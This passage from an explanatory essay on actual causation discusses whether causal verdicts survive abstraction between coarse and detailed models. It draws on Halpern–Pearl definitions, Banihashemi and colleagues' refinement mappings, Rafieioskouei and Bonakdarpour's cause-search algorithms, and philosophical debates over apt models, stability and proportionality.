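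Adding an ordinary variable can also separate two events that had the same causal status. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would be enough to burn it down. With variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match have the same status. Suppose we add a variable B, which is 1 if the match is dropped and there is no lightning, and 0 otherwise. The fire now occurs if there is lightning or B is 1. Every counterfactual about the original three variables stays the same. But B was actually 0, because there was lightning, and if we hold it at 0, there would have been no fire without the lightning. So the lightning is a cause, while the match is no longer even part of one under any of the three versions.

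### A refused loan

The equations for the rocks can also describe discrimination. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everybody else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank refuses her a loan. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check. If she had had good credit, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test.

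Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose she were a man, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the refusal. No witness makes the refusal depend on her credit in this way. Her gender corresponds to Suzy's throw, her credit to Billy's throw, and the credit check to Billy's rock.

Suppose an auditor records each applicant's gender, credit, number of grounds for refusal and final decision. The number of grounds is 1 for Alice, just as the number of hits was 1 for the bottle. The auditor's model is a constructive abstraction of the bank's procedure, and it correctly predicts what would have happened to Alice with any combination of gender and credit. But in this model, her gender and credit are jointly the cause under the modified definition, and each is a cause under the earlier versions. To tell whether the bank refused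 Alice because of her gender, the auditor needs a model with a separate variable for whether she failed a credit check.

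## What must an abstraction preserve for actual causes to carry over?

The auditor's model can miss the cause of Alice's refusal because the definitions of abstraction compare models by what happens under interventions and don't mention actual causes. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) say that earlier work on abstracting causal models either developed an exact match between the models, which may not exist, or didn't try to relate the models' actual causes. We can still derive something about actual causes from the existing definitions.

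### A one-way result

Suppose that a coarse model meets three conditions. Each coarse variable has its own finite cell of detailed variables. Every coarse value corresponds to at least one setting of its cell. And there is a context map under which the two models agree, in every context, whenever we set whole cells and leave the others alone. A constructive abstraction with finite cells meets all three. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, we can then derive the following:

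If some coarse events are an actual cause of an outcome, then some of the detailed events in their cells are an actual cause of that outcome in the detailed model.

The derivation has three steps.

1. Since the coarse events X = x are a cause, there is an alternative value x′ and a witness W such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values.
2. Choose a detailed setting of X's cells that corresponds to x′. Set those cells to it, and hold every detailed variable in W's cells at its actual value. This intervention sets only whole cells, and its coarse counterpart is the intervention in step 1. The models agree, so the outcome doesn't happen in the detailed model either.
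3. Some of the detailed variables in X's cells may have kept their actual values in step 2. Move these into the witness. The remaining events meet AC1 and AC2. If a smaller part of them also does, choose a part that we can't reduce any further, and AC3 holds too. This part can't be empty, because if we change nothing, the outcome still happens.

Suppose, for example, that in the election with 99 voters in three blocs, the proposal needs 50 votes and gets 60, with 20 from each bloc. The first bloc's total is an actual cause of the result, because the proposal would have had only 49 votes if that bloc had given it 9. In the detailed model, any 11 of that bloc's 20 yes votes are together an actual cause. Ten are too few, because the proposal would still pass with the remaining 50 votes.

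The result is more useful for an event that has its own variable in both models, since its cell then has only one member. If such an event is a cause by itself in the coarse model, it is also a cause in the detailed model, but the converse may not hold.

We can infer less from joint causes. In the coarse model, which counts hits, Suzy's and Billy's throws are together the cause of the shattered bottle. We can infer that, in the detailed model, at least one of the throws belongs to a cause made up only of throws, but not which one. That cause is Suzy's throw alone. Billy's throw is part of a cause only in the coarse model, so being part of a cause doesn't carry over.

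The result also depends on using the modified definition. Under the earlier versions, Billy's throw is a cause by itself in the coarse model but not in the detailed one, which has a variable for his miss. If a witness exists, it still exists after we add variables. But the earlier versions also require a condition to hold for every set of variables that we might restore to their actual values, and adding variables can make that condition fail.

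### Where the converse breaks

The converse does not hold, because a detailed event can be a cause even when none of the corresponding coarse events is. Suzy's throw is an example, since the coarse model puts its witness, Billy's miss, into the same cell as her hit.

In that case, Suzy's throw is at least part of a coarse cause. Sometimes a detailed cause disappears completely. Suppose a sorting machine sends each letter by one of two equally reliable vans, and today it chose van 1. The detailed model has a variable for each van, which is 1 if that van carried the letter. If the machine had chosen van 2, and van 2 had still not carried the letter, the letter would not have arrived. So the machine's choice is an actual cause of the letter's arrival. A coarse model might record only how many vans carried the letter. That number is 1 whatever the machine chooses, so in the coarse model its choice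 is not even part of a cause. Many people would say that the choice of van made no difference, so it isn't obvious that an abstraction should preserve every detailed cause.

The mismatch is smaller in the voting example, where the coarse model has causes that correspond to parts of the detailed model, but the two models divide the votes differently. In the detailed model, eleven yes votes spread across all three blocs are together a cause. Changing those votes translates to changing all three totals, which would also have defeated the proposal. But the three totals together are not a cause in the coarse model, because each total is already a cause by itself.

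### Actions refined by programs

*From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes* (Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski, 2022) describes a case as a sequence of actions instead of using variables with equations. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which the starting state and the actions so far determine which facts hold. A refinement mapping links the coarse description to the detailed one. It translates each coarse action into a program of detailed actions, which may include choices and repetitions, and each coarse fact into a detailed condition.

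Their example is a rescue robot called Rob. Rob updates its software, drives to an emergency at location L1, and then either removes rubble or evacuates people. The coarse description has a single action, "rescue", whose program is to do one or the other. It also has a single fact, that Rob has aided in the rescue, which holds if Rob has done either.

Their notion of a cause comes from earlier work by Batusov and Soutchanski. The effect has to be false at the start and true at the end. Its primary cause is the action that made it true and after which it stayed true. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible or enabled it to have its effect, and repeating this step traces the chain further back. If Rob removes rubble at L1, the removal is the primary cause of the rubble being cleared. Driving to L1 is an indirect cause, since Rob can only remove rubble at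 its own location, but updating the software isn't a cause.

Here, a cause is the action that achieved the effect. Unlike Halpern and Pearl's notion, this one doesn't require imagining that somebody acted differently while other facts stayed fixed. Only actions can be causes, so a failure to act can't be one. Cases like Suzy and Billy's are also easier, because a sequence of actions can record whose rock arrived first.

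A program that contains choices can run in more than one way. Banihashemi and colleagues call it a weak potential cause of an effect if at least one run achieves the effect, and a strong potential cause if every run does. Rob's rescue program is only a weak potential cause of the rubble being cleared, because Rob could have evacuated people instead, but it is a strong potential cause of Rob aiding in the rescue.

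In this framework, a coarse and a detailed model match if the same coarse facts hold at the start, each coarse action is possible exactly when the detailed program that implements it can run, and the models still match after each such step. A theory may leave some facts open, so several models can fit it. The coarse theory is a *sound* abstraction if every model of the detailed theory matches some model of the coarse one, and a *complete* abstraction if every model of the coarse theory matches some model of the detailed one.

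They also introduce two assumptions. The first is that every detailed action is part of carrying out some coarse action. The second is that if a basic fact used to translate coarse facts holds both before and after a coarse action, it also holds at every moment in between. Their main theorems are as follows.

| Theorem | Type of abstraction | Causes carry over from | Type of cause | Other conditions |
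|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | sound | coarse to detailed | primary | both assumptions |
| 16 | sound | coarse to detailed | indirect | both assumptions; a fully specified detailed starting state; the later cause in the chain is also a cause in the detailed model |
| 18 | complete | detailed to coarse | primary | none stated |
| 19 | complete | detailed to coarse | indirect | a fully specified detailed starting state; the later cause in the chain is also a cause in the coarse model |

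In the coarse description of Rob's day, the rescue is the primary cause of Rob's having aided, and driving to L1 is an indirect cause. By Theorems 15 and 16, the programs corresponding to these two actions are causes in the detailed description. In a sound abstraction, every way of running a coarse action's program leads to the same coarse facts, so the causes that carry over are strong causes, although the definition requires only weak causes.

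### An effect that flickers

Banihashemi and colleagues use a counterexample to show why they need the second assumption. Suppose the coarse sequence is α and then β. The program for α is the single action a, which makes the effect true. The program for β is b₁, which makes the effect false, followed by b₂, which makes it true again.

| Moment | Is the effect true? | Does the coarse model include this moment? |
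|---|---|---|
| start | no | yes |
| after a | yes | yes |
| after b₁ | no | no |
| after b₂ | yes | yes |

In the coarse model, α is the cause because it made the effect true and the effect stayed true. α is no longer the cause in the detailed model, where b₂ was the last action to make the effect true. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore say that β's program is the cause. Under a literal reading of their definition for programs, however, neither action is the cause, because the effect is already true when β's program starts and doesn't stay true after α's program ends.

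The second assumption rules out this example, but it isn't quite enough for Theorem 15, because it covers each basic fact separately. Suppose a gate counts as guarded if guard 1 or guard 2 is on duty. Somebody posts guard 1. At a later change of shift, guard 1 leaves and then guard 2 arrives. The assumption is satisfied, because neither guard is on duty both before and after the change. But the gate is briefly unguarded, so posting guard 1 is no longer credited with the effect, as happened with α. We can fix this by requiring the whole translated effect, and not only its parts, to stay true throughout any coarse action if it is true before and after that action.

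Theorem 18 doesn't need this requirement if we take the definition for programs literally. If the effect is false before a program starts and true from the moment it ends, then it is also false before the matching coarse action and true from then on, whatever happens during the program.

### Searching for causes in simplified systems

Engineers have a practical reason to look for actual causes in a coarse model, since the search can take too long in a detailed one. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour search for the causes of failures in recorded runs of control systems. In one of their examples, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill. In one run, its controller first accelerates right, towards the hill, and the car never reaches the top. In another run from the same starting point, the controller first accelerates left, which gives the car enough momentum to reach the top.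 Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that the initial acceleration to the right caused the failure.

They adapt one of Halpern and Pearl's definitions to runs of this kind and leave out the condition that a cause must be minimal. Three conditions remain. First, there must be a run in which the effect follows the cause. Second, there must be a comparison run in which neither occurs. Third, the effect must follow the cause in any run where the cause occurs and the variables on the causal path are as in the first run, but the other variables differ.

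The algorithm uses two simplifications. For the first two conditions, it searches a small sample of the runs. Any run in the sample is also in the full set, so a successful search is enough to establish these conditions. For the third condition, it merges similar states to get a model that allows more behaviour than the real system. If the condition holds for everything this model allows, it should hold for the real runs too. If either step fails, the algorithm adds runs to the sample or removes behaviour that the real system doesn't have, and tries again. The first two conditions require only that some suitable run exists, whereas the third must hold for every run. The same difference limits the one-way result to the modified definition.

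The algorithm can merge states only if doing so preserves whether two runs agree on the variables on the causal path. For instance, two states of the car may have the same position and speed but different actions. If the action might be the cause, merging the states would hide the difference between a run that fails and one that succeeds.

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour state a soundness theorem, which says that any cause the algorithm finds is a cause in the full set of runs. The algorithm isn't complete, since it may never stop, and the full set contains only recorded or simulated runs. The proof also wrongly negates "if A, then B" as "not A, and B", when the negation should be "A, and not B". A counterexample to the third condition is a run that meets the conditions for comparison and contains the cause but not the effect. To repair the proof, we have to ensure that merging can't hide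 such a run. Merging must therefore also preserve differences in the variables off the causal path, which their stated assumption doesn't mention.

Abstraction saved a lot of time in simulations of a lunar lander. The version with abstraction processed 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without abstraction, a general-purpose logic solver exceeded the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs, and a direct search of the data exceeded it at 55,000.

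### Causes that raise probabilities

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) extends the method to systems that involve chance. It uses Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition, under which a cause must make the effect more probable than it is in alternatives where the cause is absent but certain other facts, the contingencies, are as they were in the actual case.

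Merged states may lead to failure with different probabilities, so the combined state has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. To be safe, the algorithm counts something as a cause only if the lowest probability of failure with it is above the highest probability without it.

In a version of the car example with random disturbances, the candidate cause is being at a certain position and speed while accelerating to the right. The numbers are the probability of passing through the candidate and then failing, and the probability of failing without passing through it.

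| Model | With the candidate cause | Without it | Is it a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.345 | 0.15 | yes |
| Coarse, with the candidate merged into a larger state | at least 0.1 | at most 0.15 | can't tell |
| Coarse, after splitting that state into three | 0.345 | 0.15 | yes |

The merged state combines details whose risks range from 0.2 to 0.9, so its lowest possible risk is too low to establish a cause. The cause reappears after the algorithm splits the state. Therefore, even if the algorithm finds no cause in a merged model, there may still be one.

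Rafieioskouei and colleagues offer two methods for handling the contingencies, which need special treatment. One divides the system into parts where all paths agree about the contingencies and searches each part. The other restricts which states the algorithm may merge. If two paths agree about the contingencies at one step and disagree at the next, they must still do so after merging. Rafieioskouei and colleagues note that otherwise they couldn't prove that the causes they find are real.

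The model that counts hits breaks this rule. The relevant contingency for Suzy's throw is whether Billy's rock hit the bottle, and the coarse model merges states that differ on this. It counts one hit whether only Suzy's rock hit or only Billy's did.

How much time abstraction saved depended on the size of the model. For a simulated F-16 aircraft trying to reach a set speed, a 13,842-state model took about 9,600 seconds to analyse directly and about 400 or 630 seconds with abstraction, depending on how the algorithm chose which states to split. Abstraction can slow down the analysis of small models. A 101-state model of another F-16 manoeuvre took about 1 second directly but 1.4 or 4.7 seconds with abstraction. The researchers added randomly generated noise to deterministic simulators, so these figures are better evidence about speed than about the causes of failures in real aircraft.

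### Abstraction at the level of mechanisms

Another way to strengthen abstraction is to compare the models' equations one at a time. In the constructive abstractions considered so far, the coarse model must give the right results under interventions, but it doesn't matter how the detailed model produces them. Lorenz and Tull introduce a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each coarse equation must correspond to a piece of the detailed model. That piece takes the cells of the coarse variable's direct causes as inputs and produces the values of the variable's own cell. Running the piece and then translating its output must give the same result as translating the inputs and then applying the coarse equation.

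Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction meets this standard exactly when its cells satisfy a condition on the arrows in the detailed diagram. In deterministic models, every path from one cell to another must pass through a cell that directly causes the second in the coarse diagram. A path that starts in such a cell counts as passing through it. They call such a division into cells simple. In models whose equations involve chance, two cells also can't share an outside influence that the coarse model leaves out.

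A constructive abstraction can fail this test. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, a detailed variable affects a variable in another cell without changing that cell's coarse value. The coarse diagram has no arrow between the two cells, and its predictions are correct. But no piece of the detailed model can produce the second cell's detailed values without taking the first variable as an input. The election model passes because each bloc's total depends only on the advertisements and its own members' background variables.

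Does the model that counts hits pass? Its cells are {ST}, {BT}, {SH, BH} and {BS}, and in the detailed model the arrows between explained variables are

ST → SH, BT → BH, SH → BH, SH → BS, BH → BS

In the coarse diagram, the throws are the direct causes of the number of hits, H, and H is the direct cause of the shattering.

| Cell | Cells of its direct causes | Explained variables with a path to it that avoids those cells |
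|---|---|---|
| ST | none among the explained variables | ST only |
| BT | none among the explained variables | BT only |
| SH and BH | ST and BT | SH and BH only |
| BS | SH and BH | BS only |

Each background variable has only one outgoing arrow, to its own child's throw, so adding these variables creates no other paths. The division is therefore simple, and it also meets the stricter conditions that Lorenz and Tull use for other classes of models.

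The condition concerns paths between cells, and the arrow from Suzy's hit to Billy's miss lies inside one cell, so the model that counts hits is a mechanism-level abstraction. Yet Suzy's throw is a cause only in the detailed model, so mechanism-level abstraction isn't enough to preserve actual causes. Lorenz and Tull leave open how important the notion is and whether all the interesting constructive abstractions already satisfy it.

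### Witnesses made of whole cells

The one-way result suggests a better requirement, which is that the detailed witness consist of whole cells. In step 2, we turned a coarse witness into a detailed one by taking all the variables in its cells. With this requirement, we can also turn a detailed witness into a coarse one.

A single event that both models keep as a variable of its own is a cause in the coarse model if and only if it is a cause in the detailed model with some witness made of whole cells. The "only if" direction follows from the one-way result. For the other direction, suppose the event is a cause in the detailed model with such a witness. Changing the event while holding the witness fixed is a whole-cell intervention, so it has a counterpart in the coarse model. The outcome doesn't happen under this intervention in the detailed model, so it doesn't happen under the counterpart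 in the coarse model either, and the event is a cause there too.

For joint causes, the condition must hold for every detailed cause made up of events that both models keep. By AC3, the coarse model then has exactly the same causes among those events. If it had a larger joint cause, some part of that cause would be a detailed cause, by the one-way result. That part would have a whole-cell witness, so it would also be a coarse cause, and the larger cause would not be minimal. So a coarse model that preserves the verdict about Suzy's throw does not add Billy's throw as a cause.

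The condition concerns how we group variables, and an abstraction can keep all the information without meeting it. Suppose we replace SH and BH with a single variable that records both values, such as "Suzy's rock hit and Billy's missed". This loses no detail, but Suzy's throw is still only part of a cause. If she doesn't throw and we hold the new variable fixed, her rock hits anyway and the bottle shatters, and if we let the variable change, Billy's rock shatters the bottle instead.

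We can sometimes meet the condition with a smaller model. Drop SH and keep ST, BT, BH and BS, with these equations:

BH = BT and not ST
BS = ST or BH

If Suzy hadn't thrown and BH had stayed at 0, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't, because the bottle shatters whenever Suzy throws. This model has only 16 possible combinations of values, compared with 32 in the detailed model and 24 in the one that counts hits, but it keeps the verdict because it has a separate variable for whether Billy hits.

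The smaller model works only if Suzy's rock always arrives first when both children throw. On Thursday, when Billy's rock arrives first, the witness for his throw being a cause is that Suzy's rock missed. The smaller model has no variable for this, so the two throws are again jointly the cause in that model. To get both Monday and Thursday right, we have to keep SH and BH as separate variables, which means going back to the detailed model.

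With more children, the number of states to keep grows quickly. Suppose ten children throw and any of their rocks might arrive first. To show that the throw that arrived first was a cause, we have to hold fixed that the other nine rocks missed, since otherwise the next rock would shatter the bottle. Because any child's rock might be first, no two hit variables can share a cell. Ten separate hit variables have 1,024 combinations, while a count of the hits has only 11 possible values.

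The Old Boys' Club Bank is an easier case. It always looks at gender before credit, so its auditor doesn't have to allow for a different order and needs only one extra variable to represent a failed credit check.

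## If the verdict depends on the choice of variables, which model is right?

The auditor who counts grounds for refusal and an auditor who also records failed credit checks make the same predictions about the bank, but they name different causes for its refusal of Alice's loan. Philosophers disagree about whether one of the auditors must be wrong.

### Causes relative to a model

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock accept that the verdict depends on the model. Once we have chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, because we can in principle check what each intervention does. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may blame a serious car accident on the design of the road, a sociologist on the pub nearby, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock consider each answer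 reasonable and think suitable variables can accommodate them all.

On this view, verdicts from a coarse model and a fine one don't contradict each other, because each is relative to its own model. But people still have to defend their models. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to justify the choice of variables, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a fair objection to it.

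One such attack applies to the first auditor, who has no variable whose value depends on which event caused the outcome. We need such a variable to argue that one event rather than another was the cause. If two people shot at a victim, for example, the side on which the bullet entered may show whose shot was fatal.

Halpern and Hitchcock also require a variable's values to be mutually exclusive. Suppose a variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. It has no value for the case where both rocks hit. In a model that uses this variable, Suzy's throw is not a cause of the shattering. Another test is whether the verdict stays the same as we add variables. If it keeps changing, a lawyer can fairly object to a model that happens to give the convenient answer.

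### Verdicts that keep flipping

Halpern studies stability using conservative extensions, which add variables to a model and preserve every counterfactual about the original ones. Dropping the added variables is therefore an abstraction that preserves these counterfactuals, so Halpern's results about adding variables also apply to this kind of abstraction.

Using the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, Halpern constructs an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which an event alternates between being a cause and not being a cause of the same outcome.

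We can build such a sequence from a story Halpern discusses. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin who could have poisoned the coffee decides not to, and the man survives. Suppose nobody poisons the coffee in any context we consider, and our first model has variables only for the antidote and the man's survival. He survives with or without the antidote, so the antidote isn't a cause of his survival in this model.

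We can now add a variable for whether the assassin refrains. The man survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard uses the antidote. Under the 2005 version, we can suppose that the assassin poisoned the coffee. The man's survival then depends on the antidote, so the antidote becomes a cause.

We can next add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Its actual value is 0, because there was no poison. If we suppose that there was poison but keep this variable at 0, the man dies despite the antidote. This rules out the antidote as a cause, just as Billy's miss ruled out his throw. We can then add a second potential assassin and repeat the process.

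| Variable added | Antidote under the 2005 version | Antidote under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| none | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| whether assassin 1 refrains | cause | part of a cause |
| whether the antidote neutralises assassin 1's poison | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| whether assassin 2 refrains | cause | part of a cause |
| whether the antidote neutralises assassin 2's poison | not a cause | not part of a cause |

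Halpern's theorem concerns the 2005 version, but the last column shows that whether a fact is part of a cause can also alternate under the modified definition. In the second row, the man would have died only if the assassin had used poison and the bodyguard had not used the antidote, so the assassin's restraint and the bodyguard's use of the antidote are jointly a cause. In the third row, we can hold neutralisation at 0. The assassin's restraint is then a cause by itself, so the minimality condition excludes the antidote from the cause.

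The modified definition is more stable for an event that is a cause by itself. As in the one-way result, the event's witness remains valid when we add variables, so the event's status can change at most once, from not being a cause to being one.

To stop the flipping under the 2005 version, Halpern ranks worlds by how normal they are, where a world assigns a value to every explained variable. The imagined world that shows an event to be a cause must be at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern also assumes that no world in which a new variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world, and that the new model keeps the old model's comparisons with the actual world. Under these assumptions, a single event that isn't a cause never becomes one in a conservative extension. In the coffee story, they rule out imagining that an assassin used poison, so the antidote is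 never a cause.

Even then, joint causes are less stable. Adding variables can make some events a joint cause and then stop them from being one, but once they stop being a cause, adding more variables can't make them a cause again. In Halpern's example, two optical scanners record a vote. Their readings become a joint cause of the candidate's victory when he adds one variable, and stop being one when he adds another.

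Halpern calls the normality assumption strong. It requires that what happened was normal as far as the new variables are concerned. This is plausible for assassins, who are usually absent. But a morning when neither child throws a rock isn't abnormal, even if both threw today.

Under the modified definition, we can rely on a coarse model's verdict that a single event is a cause, but a finer model might add causes. Under the 2005 version with Halpern's assumptions, we can instead rely on the verdict that a single event is not a cause, but a finer model might remove causes.

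Halpern isn't troubled by changes of this kind. A child may think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle and learn later that the rock has to hit it. In practice, few of the features we discover later should matter. If the verdict eventually stops changing as variables are added, Halpern and Hitchcock regard this as a strong reason to accept the model at that point.

### Which variables must a model include?

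Other philosophers want facts about causes not to depend on anyone's choice of model. So they apply the definition of causation only to *apt* models, and try to say which models are apt.

The coffee story shows why accuracy isn't enough. With a single assassin and no variable for neutralisation, it has the same equation as a story in which two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. In both, the outcome occurs if either of two things happens. Yet people tend to judge that each throw is a cause and that the antidote is not. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore get one of these cases wrong.

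Halpern's ranking of worlds by normality can separate them. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, prefers to add variables. Norms include moral rules, social conventions and statistical regularities, and these can conflict. If conventions help to determine what caused what, causation depends partly on us.

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer proposed that an apt model must include enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. By that standard, the simple coffee model is inapt because it omits neutralisation. McDonald objects that we would still need intuition to decide which structure is essential, and proposes a more precise rule, Evident Mediation.

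The rule distinguishes two ways a variable can lie between a cause and an effect. Suppose only Suzy throws a rock. Once we fix whether it hits the bottle, her throw makes no difference to whether the bottle shatters. The hit is *fully mediating*, and we may leave it out. By contrast, poisoning the coffee affects whether neutralisation occurs, but even if we fix neutralisation at 0, the man's survival still depends on whether there is poison. The equation for his survival must therefore include both variables, and neutralisation is only *partially mediating*. An apt model must include every event that would be partially mediating if we added it by itself, provided the model would remain accurate.

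This rule excludes the model with only the two throws and the bottle, because Billy's hit partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering. It doesn't require a variable for Suzy's hit. The result is the four-variable model from the previous section, which gives the right verdict. In general, if a coarse model gives a different verdict because it omits a partially mediating variable, the finer model is right.

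The rule is harder to apply to a variable that merges several others. McDonald also accepts the usual requirement that different variables stand for logically independent events. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, Martha says "hello" loudly. We can't have separate variables for whether she says "hello" and whether she says it loudly, because no intervention could make only the second true. Similarly, we can't add Billy's hit to the model that counts hits, because his rock can't hit when the count is zero. We would have to redefine the count, and McDonald's rule allows a model to omit an event that we could add only by reinterpreting its other variables. Read literally, the rule therefore doesn't require us to add Billy's hit, even though the model gives the wrong verdict without it. We would also need a rule for when to split a variable.

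One objection to Evident Mediation is that no finite model could satisfy it. For example, when a player strikes a cue ball to send another ball into a pocket, the shot works only if nothing blocks the cue ball and it doesn't explode or dissolve. According to the objection, the model would have to include all these possibilities. McDonald replies that if nothing in the situation could block the ball, whether something blocks it doesn't depend on whether the player strikes it. Blocking is then not a mediating variable, and we can omit it.

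The rule also leaves some disputed verdicts in place. Suppose an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already spilled antidote into it, and the antidote makes the poison harmless. Even if the model includes a variable for neutralisation, the definition McDonald uses counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, although the only threat to his life arose because of it. Blanchard and Schaffer suggest the definition may need changing, while McDonald thinks we could accept the verdict.

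A more serious problem is telling whether a model satisfies the rule. McDonald concedes that we partly have to check whether its verdicts match our intuitions. This makes it hard to use the rule to correct an intuition, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can claim that a variable is missing. McDonald replies that they should then have to say which one. In *Apt Causal Models and The Relativity of Actual Causation* (2022), McDonald argues that even a model's accuracy is relative to a space of possibilities. For example, the values "Suzy throws a rock" and "Suzy doesn't throw" cover every possibility only if she couldn't have thrown a brick.

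### Verdicts that survive the removal of variables

Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, takes another approach, and looks for a definition of causation whose verdicts stay the same when we remove inessential variables. An earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018), includes an example about a tax cut that needs one more vote. Donors have paid two politicians, Sammy and Tammy. Sammy votes yes. Tammy would have voted yes if necessary, but she votes no to please her constituents. In a simplified model, the equations are:

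Sammy's vote = donors pay Sammy
Tammy's vote = donors pay Tammy, and don't pay Sammy
tax cut passes = Sammy's vote or Tammy's vote

Gallow allows two operations on a correct model. The first removes a variable that no other variable in the model affects, and writes its actual value into the equations. For example, we take the oxygen in a room for granted when we say that a match lit because somebody struck it. The second removes a variable that has one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and substitutes its equation into the equation for the effect. The cause must not also affect the effect directly, bypassing the removed variable. For example, we can leave out the electric current between a switch and a lamp. After either operation, every remaining equation must still be able to produce all the values of its variable.

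We can use the first operation to remove the payment to Tammy, which leaves "Tammy's vote = donors don't pay Sammy". We can then use the second to remove Tammy's vote:

tax cut passes = Sammy's vote, or donors don't pay Sammy

In the original model, the payment to Sammy is a cause of the tax cut under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, because Tammy voted no. In the reduced model, the payment isn't even part of a cause, because the tax cut would have passed without it whatever else we hold fixed.

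Gallow's theory avoids this by following a path one equation at a time. If we hold the other inputs to the result's equation at their actual values, the result depends on Sammy's vote, and his vote depends on the payment. Removing Tammy's vote from the model doesn't break this chain, so the payment is still a cause.

Such chains also exist where many people see no causation. A model of the sorting machine that sent a letter by van 1 instead of van 2 has the same equations as the tax model after the first operation, with the two vans in place of the two votes. A theory that used only the equations would have to treat the choice of van and the payment to Sammy alike.

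Gallow separates the two cases by classifying each value of a variable as default or deviant. A causal path must start with a deviant value whose alternative is a default. Paying a politician meets this condition because paying is deviant and not paying is the default. If neither van is the default, the choice of van 1 doesn't meet it and so isn't a cause of the letter's arrival. The coarse model, which records only how many vans carried the letter, gives the same verdict, so here Gallow's theory supports the coarse model's verdict over the Halpern–Pearl verdict in the fine model.

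Gallow concludes that a model is incorrect if it treats a cause and a mere backup symmetrically, because no theory could then tell them apart. Such a model wrongly implies that the two events affect the outcome along separate paths. In the bottle case, this argument supports the finer model. It rules out the model that counts hits, even though that model satisfies Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition of abstraction. McDonald points out that Gallow explains what we may remove from a correct model, but not how to check whether the model we start with is correct.

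Gallow's theory has other problems. It depends on which values are defaults, but Gallow doesn't give a general account of what makes a value a default. It also counts an event as a cause when it prevents something else from preventing the outcome, as when a burglar's accomplice disables an alarm that would have stopped the burglary. People disagree more about such cases than about ordinary causes. And on this theory, some events aren't causes of outcomes that depend on them. Suppose a plant dies after a neighbour breaks a promise to water it. The plant would have lived if either that neighbour or another, who had promised nothing, had watered it. If only breaking a promise is deviant, only the first neighbour's failure is a cause. Many people agree with that verdict, but it depends on the kind of norm that McDonald wants to keep out of causation.

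In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe Gallow's theory as perhaps the current high point of the counterfactual approach, but argue that their own analysis fits people's causal judgments better.

### Red or scarlet?

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo argues that the coarser of two causes can be the better one. A pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Yablo says the cause was the triangle's being red, not its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. He holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning it should include enough to produce the effect and nothing the effect didn't need. He uses this idea to argue that a person's decision can be a better candidate for the cause of an action than the exact state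 of their brain.

James Woodward restates proportionality in terms of variables. A good variable captures the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and doesn't distinguish between values that make no difference to the effect. A variable for whether the triangle is red meets both requirements. A variable for whether it is scarlet doesn't capture that the pigeon also pecks at crimson, and a variable with a value for every shade makes needless distinctions.

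Proportionality is close to Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition, under which we can merge detailed states only if they have the same coarse effects in every context. We can merge scarlet and crimson but not the two ways of having a total cholesterol of 1. Proportionality therefore favours the coarse description of the triangle and the fine description of the cholesterol. It also favours the coarse description of the letter's journey, since the letter needed a van but not van 1 in particular. It doesn't settle whose throw broke the bottle, because both models describe the throws in the same detail.

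The right level of detail can also depend on the effect. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push, while any push sets off the alarm. A solid push is proportional to the door's opening, but a push of any strength is proportional to the alarm. A model of both effects needs a variable with three values: no push, a normal push and a solid push. Halpern and Hitchcock regard it as a pseudoproblem whether the push and the solid push are separate events and which of them caused the door to open. They think we should look for a model that correctly describes the effects of interventions without being misleading.

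Laura Franklin-Hall objects that Woodward's version doesn't reliably favour coarse variables. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan also correlates perfectly with whether the pigeon pecks. We could require a variable to cover all the alternatives, but then we have to decide which alternatives are possible, as in McDonald's example of the brick. Proportionality can also favour causes that are too broad. If the pigeon also pecked whenever somebody tickled it, "the triangle was red or somebody tickled the pigeon" would be more proportional than "the triangle was red".

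Others, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, reject proportionality as a condition on causation. If a driver crashes at 150 kilometres an hour, we can say that driving at that speed caused the crash even if 140 would have had the same result. The Halpern–Pearl definitions also count that speed as a cause, since a low enough speed would have prevented the crash. Proportionality is more plausible as a guide to which of several causes we should mention. On that reading, "driving at 150" and the coarser "driving too fast" both name a cause, and the coarser description is the better explanation.

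### Causation without equations

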